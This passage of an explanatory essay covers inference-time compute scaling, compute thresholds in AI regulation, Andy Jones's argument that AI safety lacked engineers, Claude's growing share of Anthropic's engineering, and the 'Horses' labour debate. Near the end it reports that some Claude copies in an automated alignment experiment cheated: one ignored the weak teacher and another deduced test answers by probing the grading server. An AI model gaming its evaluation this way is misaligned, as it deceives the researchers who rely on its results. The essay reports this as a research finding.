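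Reinforcement learning seems to trade off against thinking at yet another rate. Both of o1's charts appear to cover a hundredfold range of compute, although OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes. As Ord reads them, a hundred times more thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At those rates, ten times more reinforcement learning improves accuracy as much as about three times more thinking. In Hex, where the agents were trained only by reinforcement learning, ten times more training had the same effect as fifteen times more search.

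Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying on Ord's estimate, which comes from a few points on unlabelled axes. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scales than o1's, a newer reinforcement learning method improved with compute more than twice as fast as an older one.

### What Hex leaves out

Hex is finite and ends with a clear result, so a search can always determine who won, and in principle a large enough search would play perfectly even with a poor network guiding it. Language models have no such guarantee. Their scores often level off well short of perfect, and past that point extra computing doesn't help or makes the answers worse. Most of their tasks also have no equivalent of perfect play, so there is no fixed standard for measuring how much they could still improve.

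Extra attempts help most when something can pick out the right one. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, where it generated many programs for each problem and could submit 50. Submitting 50 at random would have earned 156 points on average. Using test cases and a learned scoring function to choose them raised the score to 213. When OpenAI relaxed the rules to allow 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362 without any selection method, enough for a gold medal, because the contest's own judging system did the checking. Essays and business plans have no such system to check them. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that drawing more candidate answers beats adding training data when the scoring function is accurate and the task is easy enough, and that the advantage shrinks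 as the task gets harder.

Language models also have to learn during training how to use extra computing to reason, whereas AlphaZero's search is a fixed procedure that a programmer can run on any network. Ord estimates that in one early case, reinforcement learning let a model make productive use of about 30 times more reasoning, and that this raised its scores much more than the improved quality of each step did. Some training compute therefore makes test-time compute useful, which a simple exchange rate between the two cannot capture.

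Developers should also train a model differently if it can make many attempts at each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) chooses the model's size, its training data and the number of attempts together. The best plan uses a smaller model and more training data than the standard recipe recommends. This fits the break-even calculation, since a model that answers each question many times needs more computing during use.

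### Ord's argument about governance

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets it at 10^26. Ord worries that extra inference compute can make a model as capable as those above the threshold while its training compute stays below it. His example in the Forethought essay is a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. A regulator could count inference too, but the same model might then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, whereas the present rules are meant to identify dangerous systems rather than dangerous uses of them.

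Ord also expects heavy inference to reduce a model's first impact on the world, because if a model needs 100 times more inference for each task, the chips that trained it can run only a hundredth as many tasks at once. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give researchers time to study them. Stealing a model would be less useful to a thief who wants to run it at scale, because the thief would still have to pay for the inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version of the argument, adds an important exception for someone who wants help with a biological weapon. That person may need only a few very good answers, and so could afford heavy inference on a stolen or freely available model.

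Ruiloba Portilla examined the threshold argument because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, has proposed banning training runs above 10^24 operations. He found that models with more training scored higher at every token budget, and that returns to extra tokens diminished in every period he studied. He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model generally gained more from each extra token on the harder tests, while the smaller one generally gained more on the easier tests. That result is reassuring for thresholds, since the tasks regulators worry about most are likely to be hard.

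His figures are close to Ord's rate, however. If replacing each factor of ten in training takes 14 times the tokens, 10,000 times the tokens would replace about three and a half orders of magnitude, slightly more than the three in Ord's example. The disagreement is about how much training extra tokens can replace before performance levels off. Jones's searches covered less than three orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* puts the limit at "often a few orders of magnitude". Ord acknowledged these plateaus from the start but thought companies were quickly pushing them back. Ruiloba Portilla also found that on most tests newer models could use more tokens before they stopped improving.

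In his revised version, Ord writes that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds but does not necessarily mean abandoning them, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. The high cost of using a model may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 at first could cost $500 two years later. Falling prices weaken Ord's point about expensive early systems, but they also make heavy inference on a small model easier to afford.

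Ord's other way around a threshold is to use inference during training. A developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats. AlphaZero improves in this way. In October 2025 Ord noted that no laboratory was known to have made the full cycle work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe it in public data either, but he found that companies were training ever smaller models on more data, and that the cost of running them was falling fast. Both trends make it cheaper to produce the long, high-quality answers the method needs.

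Regulators who test models directly face the immediate problem of how much compute to allow during a test. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the usual compute limits on AI agents changed which tasks they could solve and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

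## Why did Jones say AI safety was short of engineers, and is it still?

Jones could run the Hex experiments alone on a few graphics cards, but the language models he worked on at Anthropic were far too large for that. On 23 November 2021, in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, he argued that a shortage of good programmers was holding back research into making such models safe.

### From GPT-3 to a shortage

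His argument begins with GPT-3. Until 2020, people who feared that AI might one day threaten humanity could do little more than predict how it might go wrong. Jones did not think GPT-3 was such a threat, but he thought it plausible that it already had some of the faults of future systems, and that fixing them there would help to fix them later. Researchers could now run experiments on a real, if weak, system, and Jones wrote that AI safety had "suddenly developed an empirical subfield". He added that experiments should never be the whole field.

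Jones estimated that such experiments need hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code per project. Few people in AI safety had learned to work on software of that size before 2020. He wrote that Anthropic would always like more researchers and operations staff, but that a shortage of engineers limited its safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt the same.

Jones also thought research and engineering were merging. Many engineers expect researchers to write a rough prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up. He believed this expectation led good engineers to apply for research posts, where they did badly because employers judged them on their weaker skills. With large models, even the prototype takes serious engineering. He pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers and that one of Anthropic's purest researchers had just spent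 a week rewriting a protocol that programs use to call one another.

Jones offered readers a two-part test. The first part was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in it. Programmers submit such a change as a pull request, which others review before it joins the shared code, and Jones said this was very close to what he did all day. The second part was whether they could give a thoughtful answer when someone asked about AI and the future. A background in machine learning was optional. When Jones counted the qualifications of 24 technical staff at Anthropic, twelve had PhDs, nine in physics and none in machine learning.

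Jones was also recruiting for his employer. Six days after the essay appeared, he sent it to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list and called it "a long-form pitch for the role" in the email, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021). His claim of a shortage could still be true, since a company that is short of engineers has good reason to advertise. But almost any employer would like more excellent applicants, and Jones gave no figures that would show a real shortage, such as how long jobs stayed open or how many experiments were waiting.

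The text online today differs slightly from the 2021 original. Its list of places to apply includes Apollo Research, which was founded in 2023. The original list included Cohere, a language model company, and readers asked at the time what Cohere was doing about AI safety.

### Who could apply

One reader objected that asking people for their thoughts on AI's future selects for good talkers, who may be poor programmers. The reader argued that other technology companies already reject applicants who speak well but can't code, so Anthropic would see an unusually large share of them, and that publishing the question let them rehearse. Jones replied that the test was only for engineers to apply to themselves. He declined to discuss Anthropic's actual interviews, partly for the reasons the reader had given. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check whether the real interviews avoid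 the problem.

Other readers doubted that there was a shortage of willing people. A self-taught web programmer complained that the field kept calling AI an emergency while implying that only the top 1% of programmers living near San Francisco could help. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, had recently received about 500 applications for 30 places on a machine learning course.

Jones said that Anthropic wanted "very, very good software engineers", and that most programmers interested in AI safety lacked experience with numerical software or with programs that run across many machines. He and several colleagues had tried to define a great engineer more exactly, but gave up because so much of the skill is tacit. He was more encouraging about machine learning, and said that someone who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough of it in a few months of full-time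 study. He had meant to publish a companion guide for people who could not yet pass his test, but found it much harder to write than he expected.

Anthropic also expected staff to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco. It sponsored visas, but that didn't help people who couldn't move, such as a parent who could work only part-time from home. Jones accepted that the rule "certainly loses us some talent" but thought the benefits to the company's culture outweighed this loss. The shortage he described was therefore partly a choice, since Anthropic would rather wait for engineers who met a very high standard and could come to California than relax either condition.

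A year later Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit, extended the argument to designers, product managers and web developers. It argued that researchers now had concrete ideas for safer AI and needed people to turn them into working products. One of its projects displayed each step of a language model's reasoning so that users could check how it reached an answer. Showing thousands of connected steps clearly is a design problem that requires no machine learning experience. Like Jones's essay, Ought's post was partly a job advertisement.

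### What Jones built

Anthropic's early alignment papers list who did what, so readers can use them to check whether safety experiments needed so much engineering. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) looked for simple ways to make language models helpful, honest and harmless. They compared imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers, with preference modelling, in which it learns to score answers by comparing better ones with worse ones. Preference modelling did much better than imitation learning when answers could be ranked along a scale, but about the same when they were simply right or wrong. According to the contribution statement, Jones was "central in building our sampling infrastructure", the system that generates text from trained models. He also supported work on distributed training, toxicity and data collection.

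Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used such a scoring model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Paid workers talked to a language model and chose between the two answers it gave at each turn. A preference model learned to predict their choices, and its scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. This method is called RLHF. Jones and his colleague Kamal Ndousse built the software for reinforcement learning on large language models, including the learning algorithm and its monitoring systems. They also helped with debugging, on which Jones had already written his guide.

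The main result supports Jones's case for working with large models. RLHF lowered scores on standard language tests in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, but raised them or left them unchanged in models with 13 and 52 billion. A researcher who had only small models would have concluded that safety training makes a model less capable. The result also limits how far the lesson of Hex applies, since in Hex the results on small boards predicted those on larger boards well. Training the 52-billion-parameter model took 1.2×10^23 operations before RLHF began, about seven million times as many as Jones's formula gives for a perfect 9×9 Hex player.

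In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained assistants to be harmless using a short list of written principles instead of human judgements about harm. A model answered harmful requests, used the principles to criticise and rewrite its answers, and was then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices replaced human ones in the reward for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the resulting assistants were less harmful than assistants trained on human judgements of harm. Jones and Ndousse built the core reinforcement learning software with two colleagues, and Jones also worked on evaluation and on the computing cluster. His other papers from 2022 include *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and *Measuring Progress on Scalable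 Oversight for Large Language Models*.

These statements bear out the claim about software. The RLHF paper credits about half of its 31 authors with building or running some of the software. The statements give less support to the idea that research and engineering had merged, because the 2021 paper lists some authors as core research contributors and others, including Jones, as core infrastructure contributors. They also can't show that engineers were the scarcest resource, since nobody knows what Anthropic would have achieved with ten more engineers or ten more researchers.

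A more basic objection, which a reader of Jones's essay raised about OpenAI, is that working at an AI company may increase the risk. The reply was that this depends on whether the company's safety work outweighs the extra competition it causes. RLHF made models less harmful, but it also made them more capable and easier to sell, so the software Jones built for safety experiments was useful for commercial products too. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their comparisons could help people improve AI without regard for safety.

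### The shortage moves to senior people

Engineers no longer stand out in surveys of what safety organisations lack. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that the hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. But the 38 respondents ran many kinds of organisation, so a shortage at only the largest laboratories might not appear in the list.

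MATS Research, which runs a training programme for safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that technical organisations were constrained mainly by a lack of senior people to supervise everyone else. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision and turn away promising beginners even when they can afford to pay them.

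AI safety has plenty of beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete safety research fellowships in 2026, and reports that many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that organisations want people who can lead work independently, including engineers experienced enough to make good design decisions about complex systems.

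Jones never wanted beginners either, so this is less of a change than it seems. But the interviews conflict with his view that research and engineering were merging. MATS Research found that the leading AI companies now separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. People doing the product work have to reduce harmful answers without making the model less accurate or worse at coding or following instructions. This work takes years of software experience, and companies usually fill these posts from their existing staff.

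The interviewees also said that AI coding tools were raising the standard expected of engineers. Experienced engineers notice when a tool has produced badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it all. Organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years.

### Claude passes half the test

Claude already does much of the work at Anthropic that Jones wanted engineers for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase by May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Jones was among those who commented on a draft. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity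 gain because it counts lines of code, not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much.

The practical half of Jones's test is now a standard benchmark for AI models. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report and the code of an open-source project, then checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. In about two years, models went from solving a few per cent of these problems to nearly all of them.

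In April 2026, researchers tested coding agents on something closer to Jones's own research. Each agent had three hours and one consumer graphics card to build and train an AlphaZero-style player for Connect Four without human help. The researchers ran eight trials for each of four agents and matched the finished players against a program that plays perfectly. The player who moves first in Connect Four can always force a win, but a single wrong move against a perfect opponent can give up that win. Moving first, the players that Claude Opus 4.7 built won in seven of eight trials. No other agent's players won in more than two. When the researchers began designing the task that January, none of the leading agents could do it reliably.

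Rebuilding a well-known method is easier than deciding what to do with it, and Jones's contribution in Hex was the idea of varying the board size. Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It had models suggest a next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong approach. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the work, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

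Claude has also done safety research from start to finish, on whether a weak model can train a stronger one without holding it back. The score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training closes. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5. Two people working for a week scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude, sharing their findings on a forum, scored 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour.

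The winning method did not carry over to a real product. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the experiments used small open models with at most 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. As with RLHF, the results from small models had been misleading. Some of the copies also cheated. One ignored the weak teacher altogether after finding that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and another worked out the test's answers by submitting guesses and watching how the server responded.

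Catching such tricks takes people who understand the experiment well, and they now have far more work to check. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. It also has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that doing so from the start would have caught about a third of the bugs behind its past website failures.

### "Horses"

Jones described his own experience of this change in *Horses*. Engines improved steadily for two centuries while horses kept their jobs, he says, and then between 1930 and 1950 about 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Steady progress can look harmless until a machine becomes good enough to replace what came before. He thinks something similar happened to him when Claude took over answering most of his new colleagues' questions within six months. He hopes people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects "a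 lot less".

Horses declined more slowly than Jones suggests. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States was 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960. Jones's chart counts horses per person, which makes the decline steeper because the human population was growing. Even on that measure, the fall from the 1920 peak was about 80% by 1950 and did not reach 90% until around 1960, nearly four decades after the peak.

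A stronger criticism is of the comparison with horses itself. The economist Brian Albrecht makes it in *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026), which answers the general argument rather than Jones in particular. He argues that people, unlike horses, have other kinds of work to move into, because when a machine makes something cheaper, buyers spend the money they save on other things. As manufactured goods became cheaper, Americans spent more of their income on health care, education and restaurants, which employ many people. Demand for human work would vanish only if every product could be made without any human labour, from design to delivery.

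Albrecht supports this with a deliberately pessimistic calculation. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy completely, and human labour accounts for 30% of the value of the rest. Workers would still receive 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all spending, which he presents as a lower bound rather than a forecast. That is above zero, but by his own figures labour's share is now between 55% and 67%, depending on the industry. It would have to fall by more than 90% to reach 4.5%, about as large a drop as the horses suffered. Albrecht replies that a small share of a much larger economy could still be a good income.

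Albrecht's evidence about programmers is more encouraging. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of software developers will grow by 17.9% between 2024 and 2034, although Albrecht admits that the projection could be completely wrong. Even if it is right, it covers the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about the junior posts that safety organisations expect to cut.
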